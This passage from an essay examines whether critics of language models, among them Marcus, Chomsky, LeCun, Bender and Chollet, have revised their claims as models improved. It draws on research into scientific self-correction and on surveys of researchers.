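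*Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to say publicly that they no longer believed one of their own findings. The idea came from the psychologist Dana Carney, who had announced in 2016 that she no longer believed in the effects of "power poses" that she had helped to make famous. To take part, researchers had to have lost confidence in the main result of a study that reported something new, mostly because of problems in its theory, design or analysis, and they had to take responsibility for the mistake. The organizers wanted the cases that were most embarrassing to admit, so they turned away people who had changed their minds only because other laboratories could not repeat the result.

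The Loss-of-Confidence Project received 13 statements from researchers who had lost confidence in one of their own published findings. Julia Strand had reported that people needed less effort to follow speech in noise when they watched a pulsing circle, then discovered that a programming error had delayed the timer in the condition without the circle. Simine Vazire wrote that she had run many more analyses than she reported and had picked the most striking results. Tal Yarkoni now found most of the conclusions of one of his papers "absurd on their face". Christopher Chabris no longer thought that his experiment supported a special role for the brain's right hemisphere in chess, but added that the claim might still be true. As he did, a scientist can withdraw a piece of evidence without giving up the conclusion.

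Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 scientists, of whom 44% said that they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Only 17% of these losses of confidence were on the public record. The scientists who had kept quiet gave several reasons:

| Reason for not saying so publicly | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding had not attracted much attention | 46% |
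| Might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% |
| Unsure how to communicate it | 25% |
| Worried about how others would see it | 24% |

The respondents were not a representative sample, and people who doubted their own work may have been more interested in the survey. Still, far more researchers doubt their work privately than say so publicly. Julia Rohrer wrote in Social Science Space's *Research Ethics* that almost everybody agreed the project was urgently needed, but barely anybody submitted a statement.

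The fear of losing credibility may be exaggerated. *No harm in being self-corrective* tested how members of the public judge researchers who criticize their own work. In one experiment, people trusted a researcher who admitted that findings are fragile about as much as one who said nothing on the subject. They had less trust in a researcher who presented findings as definite. But the participants were judging strangers from brief descriptions. A well-known scientist who concedes a point in a heated public dispute has opponents who will use the concession against them.

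The project is a useful model because each researcher identifies the original claim, explains what went wrong and says what they now think, but it needs some adaptation for the debate about language models. Bender and Koller's prediction that no pure language model could add three and five failed because a larger model did it, not because anyone made a statistical mistake. The project's rules excluded losses of confidence that came only from other people's results, though these are probably the easiest kind to admit. A researcher reporting a failed prediction would also have to say whether the failure affects the argument behind it. Rohrer and colleagues note that researchers fear a correction to one part of a study will discredit the rest. A critic of language models might likewise worry that withdrawing a claim about arithmetic would make people dismiss the concerns about biased data. The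 best way to prevent that is to say which claims still stand.

### The case for holding firm

Science might do worse if everyone always backed the theory that currently looks best. Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that a community may want some members to keep pursuing a theory even when all of them could reasonably agree that it is the weaker one.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 100 researchers are looking for a cure and have two independent approaches. If all 100 work on the more promising approach, they have a 70% chance of success. If 20 switch to the other approach, they have a 25% chance, and the remaining 80 still have a 68% chance because the last 20 were adding little. The probability that at least one group succeeds is then 1 − (0.32 × 0.75), or 76%. So the community gains when a minority works on the approach that everyone thinks is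 worse. Philip Kitcher showed that ambition can produce such a minority, because a scientist may have a better chance of winning credit on the less crowded approach.

It is uncertain how well ambition divides scientific work. On the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* page, Michael Weisberg explains that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two of the assumptions in models like Kitcher's and got very different behaviour. This casts doubt on the claim that the reward system divides scientific work in the best way, but it does not affect the simpler point that a community can benefit from a minority.

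The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a case where almost everyone agreed too early. In the 19th century, some doctors already suspected that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 a respected specialist examined samples from over 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, because his stain did not show the relevant kind well. Most researchers then turned to treatments for stomach acid. Nearly thirty years passed before Robin Warren and Barry Marshall began to publish evidence for the bacterium that causes most ulcers. They won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2005. The earlier researchers had behaved reasonably, since the 1954 study looked careful and each of them followed what seemed to be the best evidence.

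Zollman simulated small groups of researchers who choose between two methods. One succeeds in 50% of attempts and the other in 49.9%, but the researchers do not know this. In each round, every researcher makes 1,000 attempts with the method they think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If the better method has unlucky early results and everyone sees them, the whole group may abandon that method, and nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

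In his model a stubborn researcher is one who starts with a strong opinion, as if they had already seen thousands of attempts. Suppose two researchers both expect a method to work half the time. One holds this belief as weakly as if it rested on 4 earlier attempts, and the other as strongly as if it rested on 4,000. They then see 480 successes in 1,000 new attempts. The estimates become:

- weak opinion: (2 + 480) / (4 + 1,000) = 48.0%
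- strong opinion: (2,000 + 480) / (4,000 + 1,000) = 49.6%

A stubborn researcher is more likely to keep trying a method after poor early results, and so to discover that those results were unlucky. When researchers held only weak opinions, groups that shared all their results did worse than groups whose members each heard from only two others. When opinions were very strong, the order reversed, and groups that shared everything became much more reliable. But groups that combined strong opinions with little sharing often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds, and disagreement helped only if it eventually ended.

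*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that the benefit of sharing less information depends heavily on the model's parameter values. Other models have better supported the more general lesson that a community gains from a period of disagreement before it settles on an answer.

Zollman's results support a particular kind of stubbornness. His simulated researchers are stubborn only because they began with strong opinions. They count every result they see, lower their estimates by the right amount, and keep producing evidence about the unpopular method. A doubter who devises new tests for spurious cues does something similar. Someone who only repeats an old conclusion in interviews adds no evidence, so the simulations give no reason to think repetition helps.

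### Speaking to colleagues and to the public

In *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (2021), Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright argue that a scientist may properly publish a conclusion that is false, that the total evidence does not support, and that the scientist does not believe.

Their main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. From 1907 to 1912 he argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays consist of particles, each a pair of opposite electric charges bound together. He knew that Charles Barkla's experiments were evidence against this. In a private letter of 1910 he called his theory only the best model available for now and wrote, "I have no right to claim more." The theory was false, but his dispute with Barkla led to valuable research. It later emerged that their results differed partly because they had used X-rays of different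 energies. Both men won Nobel Prizes for work on X-rays.

Dang and Bright argue that a science makes progress when people pursue different approaches and report what they find, even though many of the reports will contradict one another and so cannot all be true. Scientists who know how often published findings turn out to be wrong may not fully believe their own. If journals required scientists to believe what they publish, they would exclude the people who judge their own reliability most accurately.

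Dang and Bright suggest that a published conclusion should be justified if the scientist's only evidence were the new study, done properly, and the earlier literature that the field expects everyone to take into account. By that standard, a researcher can properly publish a bold claim about language models that later proves false. The failure of Bender and Koller's prediction about three plus five therefore does not show that they were wrong to publish it.

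Dang and Bright do not extend this defence to statements made to the general public or to policy-makers, such as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which they say must meet a different standard. Colleagues know that a paper is one contribution to an argument and that others will attack it, but a newspaper reader who sees an expert say that a machine cannot do something will normally take this as the expert's judgement of all the evidence. In an article for Nautilus during the Covid-19 pandemic, Dang and Bright gave the example of mask research, in which some studies found that masks work and others that masks alone are not enough. Anyone who treated each of those papers as settled advice would have been badly confused.

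The boundary between academic and public statements is not sharp in practice. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was a conference paper, but newspapers covered the dispute over it before the conference took place. Scientists cannot control who reads a paper, but they can control what they say about it later, so those who have changed their minds should say so in interviews, lectures for general audiences and evidence to parliaments.

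Kitcher's and Zollman's arguments are also about which research people pursue, and a scientist can pursue a theory without telling the public that it is probably true. In the example of the cure, the 20 researchers on the less promising approach can tell a patient that it is less promising and still keep working on it. Similarly, a linguist who thinks the case against language models deserves more work shouldn't be expected to adopt the majority's view, which may be mistaken. But when speaking to the public, they should mention the best evidence on the other side and say how confident they are.

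### Three tests

These standards lead to three questions to ask before accusing someone of refusing to revise.

**Was the claim empirical?** Some of the five claims people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot" are definitions or judgements about responsibility. Someone who keeps such a claim after a chatbot proves a theorem may have a poor definition or a mistaken judgement, but they haven't refused to revise an empirical claim in response to evidence.

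A result is evidence against a claim to the extent that it was more probable if the claim was false than if it was true. GPT-3's correct sums are evidence against Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic, but a post-trained system's are not, because the prediction covered only pure language models. Weak evidence justifies only a small revision. If a test's answers may have leaked into the training data, a scientist whose confidence in the claim falls from 80% to 73% has responded correctly, though an observer may notice no change.

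**Did the person acknowledge changing the claim?** Suppose a critic said in 2020 that no language model would ever do arithmetic, because arithmetic requires understanding, and now says that arithmetic never required understanding. The new view may well be correct, but a listener who remembers only the conclusion will think the critic's position survived the evidence unchanged. If the critic says, "I was wrong about arithmetic, and I now think the important question is who is responsible for the text," the listener knows which prediction failed and can judge the new claim separately.

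## Who has changed position, and who has not?

Gary Marcus's record is the easiest to check, because few critics of language models have published as many tests, forecasts and bets. He argues that reasoning requires explicitly manipulating symbols, and that a network trained only to predict words does not reliably learn to do this. His argument differs from Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning, but he illustrated it with the same kind of evidence, sentences that a model finished badly.

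### Marcus's tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020 Marcus gave GPT-2 unfinished passages to complete. In one, someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. It completed "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Marcus wrote that current systems "can regurgitate knowledge" but cannot follow who did what to whom, where, when and why. He thought the failures showed it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

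GPT-3 appeared a few months later. In August 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticized it in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "GPT-3, Bloviator". In one of their prompts, a thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis also published all 157 of their tests, of which GPT-3 passed 71.

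The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in June 2022 with *My Bet*, a post on Astral Codex Ten describing a cycle he thought had already repeated itself. A company shows off a new model, and someone, usually Marcus, finds easy tasks it fails and says they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the objectors look for slightly harder ones.

To support this, Alexander ran Marcus's old failures through the newest version of GPT-3. By his count, it got five to seven of nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strictly they were marked, and four and a half out of six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He tried similar prompts of his own in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign of that. He thought some of the remaining errors were due to flawed questions. For example, the model continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak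 fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus had marked wrong for GPT-2. Alexander pointed out that English speakers from New Jersey rarely tell each other that they speak English.

He concluded that Marcus might be right that language models lack some kind of intelligence people have, but that none of the published failures showed this, because the next model or two corrected them.

Davis and Marcus then reran the whole set. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, counted an answer as a success only if it had no errors of content and no significant faults of style:

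| Result | 2020 (157 tests) | 2022 (80 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 71 (45%) | 40 (50%) |
| Failure | 70 (45%) | 32 (40%) |
| Flawed | 16 (10%) | 8 (10%) |

The 2020 total is higher because they ran almost all of the roughly 80 examples at two settings. They acknowledged that the new version gave fewer bizarre answers and made subtler mistakes, but they saw only a slight improvement in the score.

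They also objected that Alexander had "tipped the scales" by rerunning only the questions the earlier model had failed, since such a test can detect improvement but not deterioration. For example, one question asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join. The 2020 model correctly answered seven, but the 2022 model answered five, an error Alexander's method would have missed.

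The objection is good, because these models draw their words at random. Suppose every prompt had an even chance of a good answer in both years. If someone picked six failures and ran them again, three would come out right on average even though the model had not changed, and four or more would do so about a third of the time. The grape juice prompt shows the effect of chance. Alexander got a clearly correct continuation from the 2022 model, while Davis and Marcus got one they marked as flawed.

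But 80 examples are too few to show that the model had barely improved. If we treat the tests as independent, the true change in the success rate could plausibly have ranged from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 18. The marking was also debatable. In one prompt, a diner has cold tomato soup but no spoon, and can't eat it with a napkin. The model suggested asking the waiter for a spoon or a fork, and Davis and Marcus marked the answer as a failure because of the fork.

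The tests also did not isolate the effect of size, which was Alexander's main point. GPT-3 is far larger than GPT-2, so the results on the GPT-2 prompts are some evidence for his point. But OpenAI had trained the 2022 version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, to follow instructions, which it had not done with the 2020 version. That training may account for some of the improvement that Alexander credited to size.

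Alexander also bet money on his view against a reader called Vitor, who doubted that image generators would soon be able to handle detailed requests, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The bet was whether a model would, by June 2025, get at least three of five such pictures right within ten attempts each. After three months, Alexander announced that he had won, but he withdrew the claim when Vitor and other readers disputed the pictures. In 2025 he won with pictures from a later model, and Vitor agreed that he had.

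### Marcus's forecasts and bets

Marcus has made several forecasts that one can check against a date. The table lists four of the best known.

| Date | What Marcus forecast or offered | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would do no more than two of five tasks by the end of 2029 | Musk did not take it up |
| December 2022 | GPT-4 would impress people but would still invent facts and reason unreliably | OpenAI reported both faults when it released GPT-4 in March 2023 |
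| March 2024 | 2024 would bring several models as good as GPT-4, but no massive advance | GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025, but OpenAI announced the reasoning model o3 in December 2024 |
| December 2024 | Bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI would do fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Still open |

The forecast about GPT-4 was correct, but it is weak evidence for Marcus's view over his opponents', because Alexander also expected the next model to make mistakes. The two disagreed about whether those mistakes would persist in later models, which can't be settled by a forecast about a single model. The accuracy of the 2024 forecast depends on whether o3 was a massive advance, which people still argue about.

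The bets are more informative because they name tasks. Marcus offered Musk bets on five: watching a film and explaining what is going on, answering questions about a novel, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, and turning arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The Lean proofs of 2026 are most relevant to the last task. They show that AI can write enormous checkable proofs, but there is a great deal in the literature that nobody has yet tried to convert. The cooking task needs a robot, so it tests more than a language model.

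In the bet with Brundage, Marcus pays $2,000 to charity if he loses and Brundage pays $20,000 if *he* loses. On those terms Marcus comes out ahead on average unless the chance of AI doing eight tasks is above 91%:

2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p), so p = 20,000 / 22,000 ≈ 0.91

His willingness to bet is therefore weak evidence of his confidence, while Brundage's is somewhat stronger evidence of his own. The list also includes three very demanding tasks: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel, each with little or no human involvement. There are only seven other tasks, so Brundage can't win unless AI completes at least one of these three.

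By November 2026 Marcus was writing about a system that had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. He accepted that the problem had been solved, but gave much of the credit to Alpöge and Lean. This partly fits his older view, because Lean manipulates symbols by explicit rules and Marcus has long recommended combining neural networks with such software. But a neural network still had to propose the steps that Lean checked, and in 2020 he thought such networks had failed even to keep track of objects on a table.

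### Chomsky and LeCun

In March 2023, the linguist Noam Chomsky, writing with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, argued in the *New York Times* essay "The False Promise of ChatGPT" that such programs can describe and predict but cannot explain. For example, someone holding an apple may predict that it will fall if let go, but an explanation also covers what would happen under other conditions and why. An article in *Fortune* (2023) agreed with Chomsky that chatbots are unlike human speakers, but weighed this against the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's view that people also build much of what they say from other people's words.

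Chomsky and his co-authors made two testable claims. In one, they suggested that a program might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" by analogy with "John ate", and take it to mean that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can talk to John. Chatbots can now usually explain the difference, though the sentence has been famous among linguists for decades and the training data must contain many discussions of it.

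They also claimed that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally easily. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training small models on ordinary English and on altered versions, including one with shuffled words and one in which a verb's ending appears a fixed number of words after the verb. The models learned the ordinary version more efficiently. But in 2025 Imry Ziv and colleagues tried more languages and more alterations, and found that in most cases a model of the same type learned the natural and the impossible version equally easily. The second study supports Chomsky's factual claim, at least for small models, but it does not show that a model which can learn impossible languages fails to understand possible ones.

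Chomsky has not published a revision. In June 2023, three months after the essay appeared, he had a severe stroke that left him with great difficulty speaking, so his silence since then is not evidence that he would have kept his position.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects specifically to training them on text. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example of an object on a table. Everyone knows the object moves if someone pushes the table, but LeCun said no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Later that year, in the magazine *Noema*, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence".

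ChatGPT could answer questions about objects on moving tables soon after its release. As with the bear and the sticks, post-training may have helped, and people had by then written about LeCun's example online. But the facts behind the answer can be found in ordinary text, such as stories about people who bump into tables and spill things, even if few writers state the rule.

LeCun's other arguments are more general. In March 2023 he argued that a model which writes one token at a time must eventually go wrong. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

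(1 − *e*)^*n*

LeCun argued that even a small error rate makes a long enough answer almost certain to fail, as it does with a long series of moves in the Tower of Hanoi. His argument assumes that errors are independent and can't be repaired. Reasoning models often break the second assumption by identifying a mistake and trying another approach. Their long written solutions are evidence against his original argument.

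In 2024 LeCun compared the amount of data a child sees with the amount of text used to train a large model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the eyes send the brain about 20 megabytes per second, for a total of about 10^15 bytes. The training text was about 2 × 10^13 bytes, a fiftieth as much. But much of what a child sees is the same room from a slightly different angle, so the byte count greatly overstates how much new information the eyes supply. LeCun thinks this redundancy is useful, because a system needs regularities to learn from.

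LeCun has acted on this view. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta, where he had led AI research for many years, to start a company that would build systems with a model of the physical world. He still holds that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence by themselves. But most leading systems now also learn from images, so fewer fit his description of a system trained on language alone.

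### Hinton and Hofstadter in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, announced in May 2023 that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that." Hinton changed his mind about how soon neural networks would overtake people and whether the brain learns better than these networks do, but he had never called language models parrots.

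Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* that a human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, while the largest language models have roughly a trillion at most. Yet GPT-4, he said, knew hundreds of times more than any one person, so he thought its way of learning might be better than the brain's. One can doubt this, because GPT-4 was also trained on thousands of times more text than any person could read. His other reason, which this objection does not affect, is that identical copies of a network can learn different things and then share them by exchanging parameters, which brains cannot do.

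Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind about a claim closer to the parrot metaphor. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* about nonsense questions that he and a friend had put to GPT-3. They asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

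A year later, in a podcast interview, he described AI's progress as traumatic because "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had expected computers to take hundreds of years to match human thought, and he now felt that they might soon leave people far behind. This frightened him, so his change of view was hardly convenient. He remained critical of some of the models' writing, and in July 2023 he published a withering account in *The Atlantic* of an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice.

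### François Chollet after o3

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a test called ARC in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Chollet wrote new rules for the puzzles to test whether a system could adapt to something unfamiliar instead of recalling something similar from its training.

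In June 2024 François Chollet helped launch a prize of more than a million dollars for a system that did well on his ARC benchmark. At the time he argued that large language models mainly retrieve and apply patterns they have memorized, and that making them bigger would not change that. The scores supported his view. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model. It scored 75.7% on ARC's semi-private puzzles within the test's spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet wrote the same day that this was "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and that people would have to update their intuitions about what AI could do.

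He also made clear that some of his views had not changed. He did not think o3 was a general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also did not think it vindicated simply building bigger models, since years of that had barely raised the score. He guessed that o3 searches through possible written chains of reasoning until it finds one that works. OpenAI had also trained it on some of the public ARC puzzles, which helps with the format but not with the particular rules in the hidden puzzles.

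Chollet also made a new forecast that a harder version of the test, then in preparation, would cut o3's score to below 30%. When that version came out in March 2025, o3 scored only a few per cent. By December, though, the best systems were solving more than half of the new puzzles.

### Two mathematicians

In September 2024 Terence Tao tried OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, on problems from his own work. He compared the experience to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student, and thought that one or two further improvements might make the model competent enough to be useful in research. By November 2026 he was explaining to his readers Alpöge and Buckmaster's work on fluid equations, which they had done with heavy help from AI. He had not claimed any limit in 2024 that later systems exceeded, so he has revised his view steadily without reversing it.

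In April 2022, Timothy Gowers announced a project to write a program that would find proofs the way people do. It relied mainly on hand-written rules, the "good old-fashioned" approach to AI, after most of the field had turned to machine learning. The unit distance disproof of May 2026, which he judged good enough for a leading journal, came from a language model, the type of system he had chosen not to build. The disproof doesn't show that his project was a mistake, because one of the project's aims was to understand how people find proofs, which a language model's success does not explain.

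### Bender and Salvaggio

Bender has kept her position. In an encyclopedia article dated 14 January 2026, she wrote that claims about the "capabilities" of language models are extrapolations from finite sets of test questions. In her view, such claims remain unsupported until someone has a theory of how the system, as built, does better than chance. Her alternative explanation for apparent reasoning is that the system models the distribution of word forms and repeatedly outputs likely next words, and the people testing it interpret the result as reasoning. This is essentially the 2021 argument applied to newer systems, and she wrote it before the main mathematical results of 2026. Her later clarifications, in a May post and a June interview with *IEEE Spectrum*, mostly concern what "stochastic parrot" covers.

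Salvaggio (2026), who largely agrees with Bender, took a different position five weeks after the date on her article. *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* began with the sentence "AI technology is advancing." Salvaggio accepted that the newest products handle complex tasks efficiently and can write code, run it and rewrite it until it works. He told readers to expect "true advances" from the companies as well as hype, and wrote that critics can discuss what models cannot or should not do "without denying what they *can* do".

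He kept the parrot metaphor, and described a group of AI agents that act on each other's output as a "stochastic flock". He argued that better performance makes several of the old problems harder to see. A household budget program made for a single man may work for him because the model built unstated assumptions about his circumstances into the code. The same program may lead a single mother into overdraft fees. A small town might get a program to schedule its rubbish collection and later find that it has been sending residents' requests to a file that it deletes every night. If a government uses such tools to decide on benefits, a retiree who is wrongly refused has to find the error themselves. All of these failures can occur in software that usually works, which people are likely to stop checking.

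Bender criticized the essay in a public exchange with Salvaggio on Bluesky, which he reproduces in his newsletter, Cybernetic Forests. She wrote that she had at first stopped at the opening sentence, which reminded her of many bad research papers. She then asked which systems he meant by "AI", and how he was measuring "advancing" given the state of evaluations. His remark about denying what models can do sounded to her like an accusation against her and her co-authors on the 2021 paper, and she asked what he thought the models could do.

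Salvaggio answered that the systems can generate text, code or images, and that this is sometimes what people asked for. He said he was replying to the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans, who had argued in late 2025 that the left was missing out on AI because it took the parrot metaphor as settling what these systems can do. Salvaggio thinks serious critics never based their case on the systems being useless, so they have nothing to retract. He also said that the advance he had in mind was in marketing and user experience. That is a smaller concession than the essay seems to make, since a model's ability to rewrite code until it works is an improvement in what the system does.

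Salvaggio did step back from applying the metaphor to groups of agents, partly for a tactical reason. After defending it to a room of people who design AI agents in San Francisco, he came away thinking that many listeners stop paying attention once they hear the phrase. Bender replied that hostility to the metaphor is "not unrelated to misogyny", and asked him to consider the privilege that lets him walk away from it. Salvaggio agreed about the misogyny. His one quibble with the 2021 wording was about "without any reference to meaning", because in media studies, his field, "meaning" has senses in which a model's text does refer to it.

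### Surveys of researchers

Well-known researchers may not be typical of their field. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that the rapid growth of language models surprised many language researchers, even though their field had helped to invent the models. Surveys give a rough idea of what less famous researchers think.

Julian Michael, whose essay on the octopus appeared in 2020, and ten colleagues ran the survey closest to Bender and Koller's question in May and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), they asked whether a model that learns only from text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". They received 480 completed surveys and analysed the 327 from people who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues. About 51% of this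 group agreed.

With 327 answers, that figure is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The respondents made up about 5% of the researchers who qualified, and 58% were from the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main professional association. The statement is also quite weak, because it is about some possible model, not GPT-3, and "non-trivial" can mean many things. Someone could agree with it and still think that every existing model was a stochastic parrot.

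Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how others in the field would answer. Respondents greatly overestimated how many others thought that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field. A large majority rejected that idea, so in 2022 doubts that scale was enough were far more common than most people realized.

Two later surveys asked different questions:

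| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, May to June 2022 | 327 language-technology researchers | Could some text-only model understand language in a non-trivial sense? | 51% yes |
| *Defining Knowledge*, 2024 | Computer scientists | Do language models know things now? | 34% yes, 31% no |
| | | Could they in theory? | 55% yes, 21% no |
| | Philosophers | Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no |
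| | | Could they in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no |
| Højer and colleagues, November 2024 to January 2025 | 303 researchers from several fields | Are current systems intelligent? | 29% yes |

The questions in the table use different words ("understand", "know" and "intelligent"), and the 2022 statement was about a possible model while the last question was about existing ones. The difference between 51% and 29% therefore doesn't show that agreement fell. In *Defining Knowledge* (2024), the share of computer scientists who said yes rose by 21 points when the question changed from present models to possible ones. Researchers would have to ask the 2022 question again to find out whether opinion on it has moved.

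The last survey does give some idea of what the doubters thought was missing. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked respondents to choose which abilities matter for intelligence and which of those current systems lack. Generalization, adaptability and reasoning were chosen most often as important, each by more than 80%, and between 54% and 59% said that current systems lacked them. Only 23% thought that having a body mattered. So most of these researchers doubted that current systems had certain testable abilities, rather than being sceptical for LeCun's reasons or because language models lack physical experience.

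They were less sceptical about future systems built on similar technology. People who named creating intelligent systems as a research goal, about 16% of the sample, were more likely to call the current ones intelligent. Belief in the technology may draw people to that goal, or working towards it may make them judge the systems more generously. Højer and colleagues collected the last answers in January 2025, a month after o3's results on ARC and well before any of the mathematical proofs.

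## Is it fair to say that the critics refuse to revise?

People usually aim this accusation at a whole camp. In *The left is missing out on AI*, an article for the newsletter *Transformer*, Kagan-Kans (2026) argues that the American left has stopped asking what language models can do because it thinks the parrot metaphor has answered the question. He quotes four left-wing magazines that describe the models in very similar terms, including the *New York Review of Books*, where a writer said that chatbots "regurgitate and rearrange fragments" of earlier text. A social media post with much the same message got more than 70,000 likes. Kagan-Kans traces the view to Bender. He allows that it was perhaps defensible in 2023, when chatbots were "more toy than tool", but not now.

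### A claim that progress cannot move

Critics who follow Bender hold that a system trained to predict text cannot, in principle, understand it. Kagan-Kans objects that no progress could count against this claim, because a better model is still trained to predict text. But most readers have no interest in theories of meaning. They take "it cannot understand" as a finding about what the machine can do, and so see no reason to check what the newest model does.

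The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared the question of whether machines can think to the question of whether submarines can swim. A faster submarine wouldn't refute someone who insists that submarines don't swim, but that person would be wrong to conclude that submarines can't cross the Atlantic. A writer in *The Nation*, quoted by Kagan-Kans, makes the same mistake by basing a forecast on a view about what knowing is. The writer compares what AI knows to what a calculator knows about sums, and concludes that AI "cannot be counted on to learn and develop" as people do.

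Gita Jackson's angry reply to Kagan-Kans in Aftermath, *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, is another example. Jackson defends Bender's argument partly by pointing out that chatbots often miscount the Rs in "strawberry". Counting letters is a test of ability, and a later model can pass it. It is also a poor test of understanding, because a model receives the word as one or more tokens, not as ten letters.

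Jackson adds that predicting the next token is simple mathematics, and that doing it billions of times doesn't make it less simple. Each step is simple, but we can infer little from that about the result. Othello-GPT does the same kind of arithmetic before and after training, but only the trained network reliably picks legal moves.

Kagan-Kans compares the result to climate denial. The comparison fits critics who say that chatbots can't write working code, because anyone can check that they can. It fits critics who say that chatbots don't understand language much less well, because that question is still in dispute. Climate scientists agree almost unanimously that people are warming the planet, whereas language researchers split about evenly in 2022 on whether any text-only model could understand language.

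The magazine passages predate the unit distance disproof and the autumn's proofs, so their writers cannot have ignored those results. That excuse doesn't apply to spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), which came out on 4 October, almost four weeks after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. Its subheading says that even the most advanced models cannot "think" or "reason" as humans do. *spiked* is a British magazine that often attacks the left, so Kagan-Kans's targets are not the only ones who hold this view. The words "as humans do" make the claim very hard to refute, because it would still hold if a model reasoned well in some other way.

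### Gyges on the cost to the critics

Gyges worries more that the parrot claim hurts the critics' own cause. Gyges thinks the 2021 paper should have been at least two papers: one about environmental harm, biased data and concentrated power, which raises many valid concerns, and one about meaning, which is wrong or irrelevant. Because the two were published together, a reader who tries a chatbot and finds it useful may dismiss the warnings about bias along with the parrot claim. A reader who believes the claim may instead decide that the technology is no threat and wait for the hype to die down.

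This is plausible, but Gyges offers no evidence of how readers react. In one supporting anecdote, Salvaggio felt that listeners in San Francisco stopped paying attention when they heard the phrase. Gyges also overstates his case when he says that people have never used the argument narrowly, because Bender and Mitchell both restricted the phrase to language models in 2026. But their clarifications came five years after the paper, when the broad use was already well established.

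### The critics' replies

Critics often reply that their target was always what people do with these systems. A historian who commented on Kagan-Kans's article wrote that humanities scholars mostly don't care whether the calculator knows algebra, but do care that students get one before learning to add. The historian also admitted hearing colleagues say that ChatGPT gets everything wrong, and called this a way of coping with a problem nobody had trained them for.

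The technology journalist Brian Merchant answered Kagan-Kans at length in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, local campaigns against data centres, state laws with majority support, and public sympathy for the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023. He found more evidence in the November 2026 midterm elections. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) reported that 40 of the 41 data-centre measures on ballots across the country went against the data centres.

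These results are a good answer to the charge that the left is missing out. They don't show that the critics are right about the models, because a movement can win votes while misdescribing what it opposes. They count slightly against Gyges's worry that the parrot claim makes people passive, though many of the voters had probably never heard of the claim.

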